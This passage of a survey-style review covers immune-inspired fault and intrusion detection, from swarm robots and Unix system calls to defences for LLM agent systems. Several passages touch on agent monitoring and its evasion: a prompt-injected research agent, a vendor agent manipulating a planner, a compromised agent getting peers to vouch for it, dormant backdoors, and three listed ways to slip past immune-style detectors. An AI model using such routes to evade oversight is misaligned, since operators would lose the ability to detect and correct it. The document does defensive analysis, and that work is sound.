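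Twycross, Aickelin and Whitbrook (2010), in *Detecting Anomalous Process Behaviour using Second Generation Artificial Immune Systems*, built an example called tlr, named after the toll-like receptors of innate immunity. It monitors a running program through its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for services such as memory or file access. Linux has about 300 kinds of system call. The program's memory and file use provide the second level of information.

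1. During training, tlr records the system calls and the levels of memory and file use that occur in normal operation.
2. Artificial dendritic cells collect system calls from the running program. A cell that has collected a call matures early if it encounters an activating level of memory or file use. Otherwise it becomes "semimature" at the end of its lifespan.
3. Artificial T cells have receptors for system calls that never occurred during training. They meet dendritic cells of both kinds at random.
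4. If a T cell matches a call from a mature dendritic cell, tlr raises an alert. If it matches a call from a semimature one, tlr deletes the T cell.

An alert therefore requires both an unfamiliar call and a suspicious context, just as the earlier arrangement required both detectors to flag a case. A software update that changes both the calls and the memory use could still cause a false alarm.

The second condition gives attackers another way to avoid detection. The research agent that copied the hotel's hidden instruction used no unfamiliar tool and caused no immediate damage, so a design like tlr would probably miss it. Twycross and colleagues report, however, that tlr had a very low false-positive rate on a file server and performed better there than negative selection or the dendritic cell algorithm.

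### Tolerating what the neighbours do

These methods need either a record of normal behaviour or a measurement of harm. Robots working in a group can sometimes do without either by comparing themselves with one another. *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System* (Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues, 2013) bases a detector on the crossregulation model, a theory of how T cells come to tolerate the body. In this model, effector cells promote an attack and regulatory cells suppress it. Effector cells dominate when an antigen is rare, but regulatory cells can dominate when it is abundant and persistent, if enough of them are present at the start.

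In the detector, behaviours take the place of antigens. Each simulated agent describes its own behaviour with six yes-or-no features, such as whether it has moved recently, and receives descriptions from its ten nearest neighbours. It then simulates the two populations of cells for each combination of features. It tolerates the behaviour if regulatory cells outnumber effector cells, and otherwise treats it as faulty. An agent counts as abnormal when most of its neighbours treat its behaviour as faulty.

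In practice the detector comes close to a majority rule, as Tarapore and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that simply counting identical behaviours wouldn't work, because normal behaviour covers several combinations of features and some of these are rare. The simulated cells can respond to similar combinations, with a strength of

affinity = e^(−d / 0.15)

where d is the number of features that differ. The affinity is 1 for an exact match but only about 0.001 if a single feature differs. It's therefore not obvious how much protection a common behaviour gives to similar ones, although a very large population of regulatory cells could make up for the low affinity.

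To test detection, the researchers simulated 20 abstract agents, one of them faulty. The normal agents gathered, spread out, moved as a flock or followed a moving landmark. The faulty one moved in a straight line, wandered at random, circled or stopped. In 14 of the 16 combinations of normal and faulty behavior, the median share of time for which the group detected the faulty agent was above one half.

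Some of the failures are relevant to agents that exchange messages. Normal agents sometimes joined a faulty one moving in a straight line, which made its behaviour look like ordinary flocking. In another run, a group formed around a circling agent. In the travel example, the planner and the vendor agent could become similarly hard to tell apart once the vendor had persuaded the planner to promote the suite.

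The detector also flagged agents that had no fault. In one run, two agents formed a small group while the others gathered in a large one. The detector correctly identified the pair as unusual, but neither agent was faulty. Tarapore and colleagues suggest giving flagged agents a further test designed for their task.

### More realistic robots

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, adapted the method to simulated e-pucks, wheeled robots 7.5 cm across. The robots had noisy sensors and could observe only neighbours within one metre. Every ten seconds they repeated this procedure:

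1. Each robot estimates its neighbours' six features and shares the estimates. A majority vote settles any disagreement about a feature.
2. For nine seconds, each robot repeatedly runs the cell simulation and counts how often it classifies each observed behaviour as abnormal.
3. In the last second, the robots vote on their neighbours. A decision needs more than five votes, and the robots then pass it on to the rest of the swarm.

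Twenty robots worked in an area three metres square. Nineteen were normal, and one had one of seven faults in its wheels or sensors. The left wheel, the right wheel or both could stop. The front proximity sensors, which help a robot avoid collisions, could stick at their lowest or highest value or return random readings. The seventh fault added random errors to the sensor that measures the distance and direction of other robots. The researchers tested every fault with five normal behaviours, and ran each of the 35 combinations 20 times, for ten minutes each time.

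In the four simpler behaviours, the swarm detected the three wheel faults and two of the proximity faults 89% of the time on average. It did worse when the proximity sensors stuck at their lowest value (55%) and when the distance-and-direction sensor failed (32%). In the fifth behaviour, foraging, robots search for a resource and carry it to a nest. The swarm detected six of the faults 84% of the time on average during foraging, but detected the distance-and-direction sensor fault only 1% of the time.

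The figure was only 1% because foraging robots don't use that sensor while they search or return to the nest, so the fault had almost no effect on their behaviour. Dormant backdoors in language models are hard to detect for the same reason. In other runs, normal robots moved out of the way of a robot that could no longer avoid collisions, which kept the swarm working but also hid the fault. Tarapore and colleagues suggest that robots should also check themselves by comparing their own record of their actions with their neighbours' observations.

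When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm correctly tolerated them 97% to 99% of the time. If one robot has one of the easier faults and is flagged 89% of the time, while the other 19 are each wrongly flagged 2% of the time, there are on average 0.89 correct flags and 0.38 false flags at any moment. About 70% of flags would then be correct. That share would be far lower if faults were rarer than one robot in 20.

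The method raised few false alarms when normal behaviour changed. The false alarm rate stayed at or below about 1% when the whole swarm switched tasks, and rose to only 3% just after the researchers removed the resource from the foraging area. A fixed baseline could have flagged every robot after such a change. But the same flexibility would cause the method to treat a harmful behaviour as normal if most of the swarm adopted it.

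Timing mattered more. When the robots' clocks differed by several seconds, the average time to detect a fault rose from 51 to 127 seconds, and the swarm detected the fault in about 80% of runs, down from about 90%.

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, then tested the approach on seven real robots. They used three standard swarm tasks and several types of sensor and motor fault, and reported reliable detection even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation. This makes it less likely that the earlier results depended on the simulator, although seven robots are too few to show how a large swarm would perform.

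### Gradual faults and immune memory

In the simulations described so far, at most one robot was faulty. Real robots also wear out gradually, and often at the same time. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) addressed this with another immune model, in which antibodies (proteins that bind to antigens) stimulate and suppress one another.

Each artificial antibody is a short recording of a robot's behaviour, such as its speed, turning and power use. Its population grows if the robot keeps behaving that way and shrinks if other robots behave similarly. When the population passes a threshold, the system flags the robot. To model immune memory, the system can also save the recording as an example of a fault, and the populations of later antibodies that resemble it then grow faster.

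O'Keeffe simulated ten robots, one of which was wearing out. A condition of 1 meant perfect hardware, and the aim was to flag the worn robot when its condition fell to about 0.75. For worn motors, the version without memory flagged the robot for 64% to 78% of the time it spent below 0.75, depending on the condition of the other robots. Memory raised this to between 79% and 86%. Even with memory, the robot's condition had typically fallen to between 0.54 and 0.60 before it was flagged. This was later than intended, but usually early enough for the robot to return to base for repair.

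Memory was less reliable for worn sensors. One round of learning helped, but after a second round the system could produce at least as many false alarms as correct detections. Each new example came from a robot in slightly better condition, so the remembered faults moved closer to normal behaviour. O'Keeffe suggests also storing examples of normal behaviour, which would reduce the growth of recordings similar to those examples.

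When the system used memory and the fault was motor wear, false alarms were rare with up to five of the ten robots deteriorating, and began to rise at six. O'Keeffe suggests covering faults that affect most of a swarm by combining comparison between robots with a model of normal behaviour prepared in advance, much as the body combines adaptive and innate immunity.

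## How have these designs performed in intrusion detection?

Immune-inspired detectors have a longer record in computer security than in robotics. Researchers have used them to protect single programs, office networks and groups of wireless devices. Most of the tests are small, but they give some idea of what a second tier adds.

### A profile of system calls

In 1996, two years after their work on negative selection, Forrest and several colleagues applied the idea of a "self" to running programs. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* proposes defining a program's self by the order of its system calls. A mail server handles many kinds of messages, but its code makes system calls in a limited number of short patterns. An attacker who takes control usually makes the server do something else, which changes those patterns.

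The 1996 version recorded which calls could follow one another within a few steps. A 1998 version, which Twycross and colleagues describe, stores whole sequences of six calls. Sequences of three are enough for an example. Suppose a program normally makes these calls:

open, read, read, close, open, read, write, close

Sliding a three-call window along this trace gives six sequences, from "open, read, read" to "read, write, close", which form the profile. Later the program calls open, read, write, read, close.

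| Sequence in the new trace | In the profile? |
|---|---|
| open, read, write | Yes |
| read, write, read | No |
| write, read, close | No |

Two of the three sequences are new, but the program normally uses every call in them, so a list of permitted calls would have missed the change. The 1998 version also compares each new sequence with the stored ones, position by position. Both new sequences differ from a stored one in only one position, so they are weak evidence. The detector raises an alert only after enough mismatches.

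Forrest and colleagues found that such profiles stayed stable during normal use of standard Unix programs. The method also detected several common intrusions involving sendmail (a mail server) and lpr (a printing program). These early experiments used known attacks. An attacker who knows the profile can try to do damage using only the sequences in it. Somayaji's later system, pH, responds to unusual calls by delaying the program that makes them. If the alarm is false, a delay does less harm than stopping the program.

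### LISYS and the human second signal

Hofmeyr and Forrest applied similar ideas to a network in LISYS, which they described in *Immunity by Design* (1999). Each computer on the network has its own set of detectors, which are random strings of 49 bits. The system encodes each new connection in the same form, recording which computers are involved and which service they use. A detector goes through several stages:

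1. During a trial period, the system discards the detector if it matches any traffic.
2. A detector that survives becomes mature, but only for a limited time. If it finds too few matches, it dies and a new random one takes its place.
3. If it finds enough matches, it raises an alarm.
4. A human operator decides whether the alarm is real. Confirmation turns the detector into a long-lived memory detector that needs fewer matches next time. Without confirmation, the system discards it.

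*An Immuno-Inspired Approach to Misbehavior Detection in Ad Hoc Wireless Networks* (Drozda, Schildt and colleagues, 2010) reports that the operator had 24 hours to confirm an attack. This confirmation is the second signal, like the one that T cells need from dendritic cells. Requiring it removes detectors that react to new but harmless traffic, such as the first connection to a new printer. But the system treats an alarm as false if the operator doesn't respond, so it will delete detectors that have found a real attack if the operator is away for a long weekend. Someone also has to check every alarm, and Axelsson expected people to stop taking that task seriously.

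### Checking on a neighbour in a wireless network

Drozda and colleagues replaced the human with a second measurement that used more resources. They studied ad hoc wireless networks, in which devices pass data to one another in small units called packets, without a base station. Each device is an agent that should forward other devices' packets. It may fail to do so because it is faulty, an attacker controls it, or its owner wants to save battery power.

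Suppose device A sends packets to device B, which should forward them to device C. The standard check is a watchdog. After each transmission, A keeps its radio on and listens for B to pass the packet along. This is accurate, but it prevents the radio from sleeping, and a radio that is idle or receiving uses about 12 to 20 times as much power as a sleeping one. The two-tier scheme therefore starts with something cheaper:

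1. A and C each summarise their own traffic over a fixed period, including gaps in the packet numbers, variation in delays and the number of known routes.
2. C sends its summary to A by way of B.
3. A small decision tree on A compares the two summaries. If nothing looks wrong, the check ends there.
4. If the comparison casts suspicion on B, A turns on the watchdog. A marks B as misbehaving only if a second decision tree, which uses the watchdog's measurements, agrees.

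If A sends 25 packets in 50 seconds and B drops 30% of them, only 17 or 18 reach C, so C's summary has gaps in the numbering that A's does not. B has to relay C's summary to A, and since the gaps are evidence against B, it has a motive to block or alter the summary. If the summary doesn't arrive in time, A switches to the watchdog anyway. Authentication and sequence numbers stop B from changing a summary or resending an old one.

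Drozda and colleagues simulated 1,718 stationary devices in an area about three kilometres square. Fifty connections were active at a time, each seven hops long and carrying one packet every two seconds. In some runs, 236 devices dropped 30% of packets or delayed 30% by a tenth of a second, although only 20 to 30 of them had traffic to interfere with at any moment. Other runs contained 20 wormholes, which are private links between two distant devices that cooperate to attract traffic. They ran each condition 20 times for four hours and analysed results for 20 busy devices.

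Each pair in the table gives recall, then precision, for all three kinds of misbehaviour combined. Drozda and colleagues define their "false positives rate" as the share of flags that were wrong, so the table lists one minus that rate as precision.

| Period covered | Comparison alone | Watchdog alone | Both tiers | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 93.6% / 96% | 98.2% / 99% | 93.4% / 99% | 83% |
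| 100 seconds | 90.3% / 95% | 97.8% / 99% | 90.0% / 99% | 91% |
| 250 seconds | 84.2% / 91% | 97.5% / 99% | 84.7% / 99% | 95% |
| 500 seconds | 76.4% / 85% | 97.2% / 98% | 78.9% / 98% | 97% |

The second tier removed most of the comparison's false alarms but couldn't catch misbehaviour the comparison had missed. In the last two rows, recall is slightly higher for the two tiers together than for the comparison alone. This would be impossible on the same data, but the figures come from separate experiments and the differences are within the margin of error. Longer periods save energy because C sends fewer summaries, but averaging over more packets hides more of the misbehaviour. Even so, the results are better than those of two earlier immune-inspired detectors for wireless networks, which caught about 55% and 70% of cases when the only misbehaviour was dropping packets.

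Adding the comparison did not make the watchdog more precise. With 50-second periods, the comparison wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless cases, so screening with it first would have removed about 98% of the watchdog's false alarms if the two tiers' errors were independent. But precision stayed at 99%, which suggests that the same unusual traffic caused false alarms in both. About 37% of the 50-second test cases involved misbehaviour. In a network where only 1% did, precision would fall to about 64% if the error rates stayed the same.

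Wormholes were the hardest to find, with a recall of 81% for both tiers at 50 seconds, compared with 95% for dropped packets and 94% for delayed ones. A wormhole may carry only a small part of a device's traffic, so the rest looks normal. The witness, C, could also be the other end of the wormhole, in which case A would be asking one colluder about another. The comparison handled this partly by using A's own routing table, which changes when a wormhole makes distant devices appear close.

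Drozda and colleagues calculated the energy savings with a model. For one-kilobyte packets, overhearing one takes about 0.54 millijoules, and sending a summary from C to A takes 1.85. A watchdog that listens to 250 packets over 500 seconds therefore uses about 135 millijoules. In a network without misbehaviour, the two-tier scheme with 50-second periods uses about 23 millijoules, because the watchdog starts only on false alarms.

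The 97% saving for 500-second periods assumes that the watchdog listens for only 50 seconds after a warning. If it had to listen for the full 500, the same formula would give a saving of about 84%. The saving also depends on packet size. The simulated packets were only 68 bytes long, and at that size overhearing uses less energy, so the saving with 50-second periods falls from 83% to 52%. That is still useful for a battery-powered sensor, but it is far below the "almost two orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract.

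Drozda and colleagues use the biological labels rather loosely, though this doesn't affect how the scheme works. They first compare the low-overhead tier to innate immunity and the watchdog to adaptive immunity, but later suggest the reverse.

### Testing a second-generation system

The tlr system of Twycross and colleagues also requires two signals, an unfamiliar system call and unusual memory or file use. They tested it on an old file server with known security flaws. For normal activity, they replayed 55 different sessions from a real server at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They also used four successful attack sessions. Three exploited a flaw that gave the attacker control of the server, and the fourth used the server to scan another machine.

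The researchers combined these sessions into 40 scenarios of about 50 minutes each, half of which contained a successful attack. Four of the other 20 contained a failed attack, which the detector was supposed to ignore. If it raised alarms for failed attacks, an attacker could hide a real intrusion among them.

| Detector | Attack scenarios flagged (of 20) | Other scenarios flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
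| List of permitted calls | 18 | 12 |
| Negative selection | 18 | 12 |
| Memory and file use alone | 20 | 20 |
| tlr with one memory signal | 14 | 4 |
| tlr with memory and one file signal | 12 | 4 |
| tlr with memory and two file signals | 15 | 3 |

Negative selection gave the same results as the list of permitted calls. With only a few hundred possible calls, a complete set of detectors for everything outside the list is equivalent to the list itself. Memory and file use were useless alone because every scenario contained some unfamiliar level, but they removed three-quarters of the false alarms when tlr combined them with system calls. In a separate study of the same data, the dendritic cell algorithm caught every attack but had a false-positive rate of 83%.

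tlr's false-positive rate was 15% at best, though Twycross and colleagues call it very low. The real server handled about 170 sessions a day, enough for six scenarios, so tlr would raise roughly one false alarm a day. The true number might be lower, because most real sessions repeated one another and the researchers had removed the repeats. tlr also missed five attacks, while the simple list missed two, so the simple list could be the better choice for a server that holds valuable data.

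Small differences between the versions of tlr mean little. The second version caught fewer attacks than the first, even though an extra signal gives the artificial dendritic cells more ways to mature and so should not make attacks harder to detect. This was probably due to chance, as tlr relies on random meetings between cells. The researchers also chose the memory and file signals after plotting them for all the normal and attack sessions, an advantage tlr wouldn't have against an unknown attack.

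The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, the sequence profiles of the 1990s. All of these detectors consider system calls one at a time, so the test doesn't show whether tlr would do better than those profiles. Twycross and colleagues acknowledge that established methods might do as well as tlr if they also used memory and file signals.

### Slips Immune

Slips is an open-source intrusion detection system that monitors network traffic. The research group Stratosphere develops it and is rebuilding it around ideas from immunology under the name Slips Immune. Stratosphere's *Architecture Design of Slips Immune* divides evidence into attack patterns, such as a computer scanning another for open ports, and danger signals, such as a computer suddenly changing its usual behaviour.

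If a laptop on an office network starts scanning the other computers, which is an attack pattern, the computer running Slips blocks the laptop in its own firewall. If a danger signal also appears, Slips isolates the laptop from the whole local network by ARP poisoning, a technique that attackers also use. Computers on a local network find one another through hardware addresses, and Slips repeatedly announces a false one for the laptop so that nothing can reach it.

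The firewall block cuts one computer's connection to the laptop, while isolation cuts the laptop off from every other computer. Stratosphere's *Immunology-inspired model for Slips* therefore requires two independent confirmations before any disruptive action, and warns that two signals from the same data count as one.

The design may not always meet that standard. A technician's authorised network scan matches an attack pattern and also changes the behaviour of the technician's laptop, so one harmless action could produce both signals. The design also counts alerts from other copies of Slips as danger signals. These copies observe the network from different places, but they use the same detectors and could make the same mistake.

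The published documents describe a mixture of plans and working software. The table compares the design with what Stratosphere has documented as built.

| Part | Design | Working version |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall block | Follows an attack pattern | Works on Linux and ends automatically if no more evidence appears |
| Isolation | Requires an attack pattern and a danger signal | Starts after an alert, with no separate danger signal mentioned |
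| New detectors | Scripts for Zeek, a network monitor, discarded if they match any harmless traffic | Text patterns, discarded if they match harmless text too strongly |
| Expiry of detectors | Weak detectors deleted after a set number of days | Not described |

The two newest parts are the detector generator and a module called T Cell, which Stratosphere's *New Slips version v1.1.23 is here!* lists as new features. According to Stratosphere's *Adapting Detections in Slips with Immune Pseudo-Generated Regexes*, the generator uses a language model to produce one text pattern at a time. Each pattern describes a type of name that appears in network traffic, such as a domain or the name of a downloaded file. Slips rejects patterns that are invalid or obviously too broad, then compares the rest with harmless examples.

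The harmless examples include popular domains and the computer's own traffic from periods without alerts or evidence. Using local traffic should reduce false alarms, but an attack that Slips misses can end up among the harmless examples. The generator would then reject patterns that could have detected that attack.

Stratosphere's *Adaptive Response in Slips IDS as Immune T Cells* explains how Slips uses the surviving patterns. When another part of Slips reports an attack pattern, T Cell checks whether the names involved match a stored detector. If they do, it calculates a danger score for the responsible computer from recent attack patterns and danger signals. A high score activates a response, and T Cell then contains the computer if the threat is new and growing, or stores the pattern in memory if the threat is familiar and fading.

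Adding the two kinds of evidence is a weaker test than requiring both. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 5, five attack patterns would reach the threshold without a danger signal, and the post doesn't mention a separate rule to prevent this. Stratosphere's *ARP Poisoning* likewise describes isolation as a response to an alert. The working system may therefore not yet enforce the design's safety rule.

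A mistaken isolation would usually keep the technician offline for between one and two hours, because Slips divides traffic into periods that usually last an hour and isolates a computer for the rest of the current period and all of the next. There is also a risk similar to an autoimmune disease, in which one copy of Slips mistakes another's ARP poisoning for an attack and blocks it. Stratosphere's *Possible Risks of ARP Poisoning* proposes to prevent this by having the copies recognise one another and keep trust scores.

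None of these documents gives a recall or false-positive rate for the immune features. The documentation index, Stratosphere's *Slips Immune*, lists evaluations of the language models that summarise incidents and assess risks, and a page about performance on the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but no test of how many attacks the system detects. NGI's *Slips Immune I*, a page from a European funding programme, gives the project's status as "Early research demo". Slips Immune is a useful, detailed example of a two-signal design, but these documents provide no evidence yet that it works better than ordinary Slips.

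### Why good test results seldom lead to working systems

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for networks while operators used so few. They argued that intrusion detection lacks several of the conditions that make machine learning succeed elsewhere, though they didn't reject machine learning itself.

"Outside the Closed World" mainly argues that anomaly detectors are hard to train because they have only normal activity to learn from, whereas a spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. Learning from normal activity alone works if the training data cover everything normal (the "closed world" of the title), but real networks keep producing harmless activity that nobody has recorded before.

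Mistakes also do more harm in security. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Even when a system correctly reports unusual activity, the operator still needs to know whether it is an attack, which often depends on local rules that aren't in the traffic. Sommer and Paxson call this a semantic gap. Good tests are also scarce because real traffic contains private information, so researchers often have to simulate traffic or reuse old collections.

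The studies above have some of these weaknesses. Drozda and colleagues trained their decision trees on labelled examples of the same three kinds of misbehaviour that they later tested, so the trees' high recall is weak evidence that they would detect a fourth kind. The simulated devices in that study also sent packets at perfectly regular intervals. Twycross and colleagues had real normal sessions, but only four successful attacks.

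Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the semantic gap has become smaller but still exists. Snowflake's second-stage model can take a user's permissions into account, but most of the sessions flagged by another Snowflake detector were still authorised work.

Unfamiliar but harmless behaviour can still cause false alarms, as it did when AcMAS was tested on a new kind of task. Tests can still mislead. For example, the failure-attribution model of Duan and colleagues did far better on artificial failures than on natural ones.

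The systems that have clearly succeeded in operation mostly fit Sommer and Paxson's argument. Facebook's classifiers, TikTok's video filter and Anthropic's jailbreak defence all learned from examples of what they were meant to catch. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is closer to the kind of system Sommer and Paxson doubted. Its language-model stage may make the approach practical, but that is hard to judge without error rates.

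## Where do biologically inspired designs fall short?

Negative selection, which discards random detectors that match normal data, can become extremely expensive as the record of normal behaviour grows. Forrest and colleagues gave a formula for the cost in their 1994 paper. Let N be the number of normal strings, P_M the chance that a detector matches a random string, and P_f the share of abnormal strings the operator is willing to miss. The number of random candidates the system has to generate is about

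−ln(P_f) / (P_M × (1 − P_M)^N)

The first part, −ln(P_f) / P_M, is the number of detectors the finished system needs. The second, (1 − P_M)^N, is the chance that a candidate matches none of the normal strings and so survives. With P_M = 0.051 and P_f = 0.1, the system needs only about 45 detectors, but it may have to generate a huge number of candidates to find them.

| Normal strings | Share of candidates that survive | Candidates needed |
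|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 8,500 |
| 200 | 0.003% | 1.6 million |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 300 million |

The number of candidates to test doubles for about every 13 normal strings added. With 1,000 normal strings, a computer testing a million candidates a second would need about 77 billion years.

The problem can be somewhat milder than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that normal strings are unrelated, but real ones often resemble one another and rule out many of the same candidates. The operator can also choose narrower detectors. For 200 normal strings, a P_M of about 0.005 requires the fewest candidates, about 1,250, of which roughly 460 survive. But P_f is the chance of missing a random string, and an intruder's activity is rarely random. If it resembles normal activity, more of the detectors that could match it also match something normal, so the system discards them and the real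 miss rate is higher than P_f.

Kim and Bentley (2001), in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested negative selection on real network traffic and found a severe scaling problem. They concluded that it should filter out bad detectors produced by some other method, rather than produce good ones itself. Slips Immune now uses it this way, to filter patterns that a language model proposes.

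### Comparisons with ordinary statistics

Later versions of negative selection replaced strings with lists of numbers, partly to avoid the scaling problem. Each detector became a sphere in the space of possible measurements. In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (2005), Stibor, Mohr and colleagues compared this version with two alternatives. One drew a sphere around each normal example and flagged anything outside all the spheres. The other was a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around normal data. Unlike the support vector machine, negative selection needed abnormal as well as normal examples to become accurate, although learning from normal data alone was supposed to be its main attraction.

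Stibor, Timmis and Eckert reached a similar conclusion in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (2005). Negative selection detected too few attacks to compete with statistical methods on KDD, a widely used collection of simulated network attacks. KDD is old and artificial, so the ranking might differ on real traffic. But the tlr experiments gave a similar result on sessions from a real server, where negative selection did exactly as well as a list of permitted system calls.

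Defenders of negative selection have a good answer on cost. Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative Selection Algorithms on Strings with Efficient Training and Linear-Time Classification*, showed that the two most common matching rules, including r-contiguous bits, don't require any detectors. Their program builds a small machine called an automaton directly from the normal strings. It reads a new string one character at a time and gives the same verdict as the full set of detectors would. Training time grows in proportion to

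number of normal strings × string length × r × alphabet size

For 1,000 strings of 32 bits with r = 8, this takes about 500,000 steps, up to a constant factor, instead of 77 billion years. Checking a string takes time proportional to its length.

The exponential amount of computation therefore came from generating detectors at random, not from the classification itself. But the automaton produces the same classifications, so it has the same unavoidable gaps, and it doesn't show that these classifications are better than those of a statistical method. It also removes the random detectors, which were the part most like an immune system. An operator who wanted to spread different detectors over several computers would have to find another way to divide the work.

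### What the dendritic cell algorithm computes

The dendritic cell algorithm avoids this problem because it doesn't need random detectors, but it has a different limitation. In *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (2009), Stibor, Oates and colleagues showed that its signal-processing step amounts to a collection of linear classifiers. Under the earlier rule, danger − 2 × safe, for example, a straight line on a graph of danger against safe signals separates the cells labelled dangerous from those labelled safe.

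A straight line can't represent some simple ideas of normal behaviour. Suppose the vendor agent usually confirms about five bookings an hour. If it confirms none, something may have blocked it, and if it confirms 50, it may be booking without permission. A weighted sum only rises or only falls as bookings increase, so a single threshold can't flag both extremes and accept the middle. Adding more cells helps little because their boundaries are parallel, as Stibor and colleagues found. An operator could replace the number of bookings with its distance from five, but would have to do the difficult part, finding a measure that works, by hand.

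This criticism applies to how the algorithm combines signals, and applies less to how it collects evidence over time and divides suspicion among several agents. A linear rule can also work very well when its inputs are informative, as the linear probe in Anthropic's jailbreak defence does. Users have to supply good danger and safe signals, and they can't learn from immunology what those are for a travel agency.

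### How agents differ from cells

The molecules that belong to a body change slowly, even though puberty and pregnancy introduce new ones, but an agent's normal behaviour can change with its next assignment. A research agent may compare train fares in the morning and read medical advice for a sick traveller in the afternoon. A detector trained on the first task could treat the second as an infection, much as AcMAS did with an unfamiliar task.

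Removing a healthy component by mistake also has different consequences in the body and in an agent system. The body replaces billions of cells a day, so it can usually lose some healthy ones safely, but a travel system can't safely lose its only planner. The body has irreplaceable parts too. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, with lifelong consequences. Agents are easier to replace than cells in one respect, because an operator can start an exact copy, but the copy may lack the original's unfinished work and will have the same weaknesses.

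The more serious difference is probably that agents can share the same weaknesses. People inherit different versions of the proteins that present antigens to T cells, so a microbe that evades one person's immune system may not evade another's. Five agents that run on the same model lack this variety, so a hidden instruction that works on one will often work on the others. Giving each computer different detectors, as D'haeseleer and colleagues proposed, makes the defence more varied but leaves the agents just as similar.

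Microbes evade immune defences through unplanned mutation and selection, whereas a human attacker can read a detector's documentation, try hundreds of attacks on a private copy and use only the one that works. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) lists three ways to get past an immune-inspired defence: wording an injection in a form that its text patterns don't cover, sending the injection through a trusted tool, or misbehaving so slowly that the agent's statistics still look normal. Immune memory also helps only when the same threat returns, so it doesn't help against an attacker who steals a database in a single attack.

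The immune system is also an imperfect model because it produces both false positives and false negatives. In autoimmune disease it attacks healthy tissue, and in cancer it can tolerate a growing tumour. Some tumours attract regulatory T cells that suppress the immune attack on them. A compromised agent that persuades its neighbours to vouch for it would have a similar advantage. Evolution favoured immune systems that kept enough people alive to have children, so their error rates are no guide to those a bank should accept from its agents.

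### An architecture without experiments

Researchers have nonetheless begun to design immune systems for language-model agents. None of the four discussed here has a published comparison with a plain cascade, the comparison an operator would most want before adopting a more complicated design.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these designs, which has six layers. The lowest layer verifies an agent's identity in hardware. The layers above it provide isolation from dangerous operations, fast rules, defences that adapt to new attacks, checks on communication between agents, and a network through which agents share "vaccines". A vaccine can be a rule or a small change to the model's weights or activations. Before deploying a vaccine, the system tests it on harmless behaviour and rejects it if it blocks too much of that behaviour.

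Shen and colleagues use "autoimmunity rate" to mean the false-positive rate, the share of harmless behaviours that are blocked. They give a typical limit of 1% to 5%, which would allow 1,000 to 5,000 false interventions a month in the earlier example of 100,000 sessions. False alarms also accumulate across vaccines. If 50 vaccines each blocked an independent 1% of harmless behaviour, together they would block about 39%. Shen and colleagues therefore require the combined rate to stay below the limit when several weight-changing vaccines are active.

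Another of their measures has a more basic problem. It rates the order in a group of agents as

1 − (standard deviation of health scores / average health score)

The system is supposed to step up vaccination when a measure based on the spread of its agents' health scores falls. If ten agents all have a health score of 0.9, the measure is 1. If one drops to 0.2, the measure falls to about 0.75, which is sensible. But if all ten drop to 0.2, the standard deviation is zero and the measure returns to 1, so the system could fail to react when every agent is compromised.

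Shen and colleagues also adapt a standard model of epidemics, with this equation for the number of vaccinated agents, V:

dV/dt = δVS + ηH − ωV

The term ηH, where H represents the system's effort to produce vaccines, adds vaccinated agents without removing any from the susceptible group (S), and agents whose protection wears off (ωV) never return to that group. The total number of agents therefore changes for no good reason, and the model can't reliably predict how an outbreak in a fixed group would end.

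Shen and colleagues call their work a conceptual framework and say they haven't yet run large-scale experiments. Their list of threats and defences may still help an operator notice a missing layer.

### Trust that spreads by gossip

Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, built and tested a system in which agents judge one another. Each agent sorts evidence about a peer into safe signals, danger signals and signs of known attacks. Once it has enough evidence, it computes

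score = (danger + known attacks − safe) / (danger + known attacks + safe)

where each term carries a weight. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score lowers the agent's trust in that peer. Whether it is positive depends only on a weighted sum, so this version of the dendritic cell algorithm also has a linear boundary. Agents then spread their opinions by gossip, which means that each one periodically averages its trust ratings with those of a randomly chosen peer.

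The researchers placed one malicious agent among agents built on GPT-4o and compared three versions of the system.

| Version | Malicious agent identified | Group decisions hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| No record of trust | 18% | 65.4% |
| Each agent's own experience | 73% | 15.2% |
| Own experience plus gossip | 94% | 1.5% |

These are large improvements, but they came from remembering how peers had behaved and sharing that information. Darabi and colleagues never removed the dendritic cell component or replaced it with a simpler score, so the experiment doesn't show whether that component contributed anything. The identification rate also doesn't count healthy agents that the system wrongly flagged.

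In their broader tests, the researchers compared the new system with four general frameworks for multi-agent systems. With GPT-4o and faults in 20% of messages, performance fell by 4.8% with the new system and by 21.6% to 65.0% with the others. None of the four was designed mainly to find a faulty agent, so the new system's large advantage is unsurprising.

Some results from a cooperative cooking game are harder to accept. At the easiest level, a faulty agent reduced both measures of the ordinary teams' success to almost exactly 70% of their fault-free values with seven of the nine models, and almost exactly 60% with the other two. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, and Darabi and colleagues don't explain it. With the small model Qwen2.5 7B, their system also succeeded 75% of the time at this level, compared with 8% for an ordinary team. Better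 fault detection can't explain that gap, because the ordinary team had no faulty agent.

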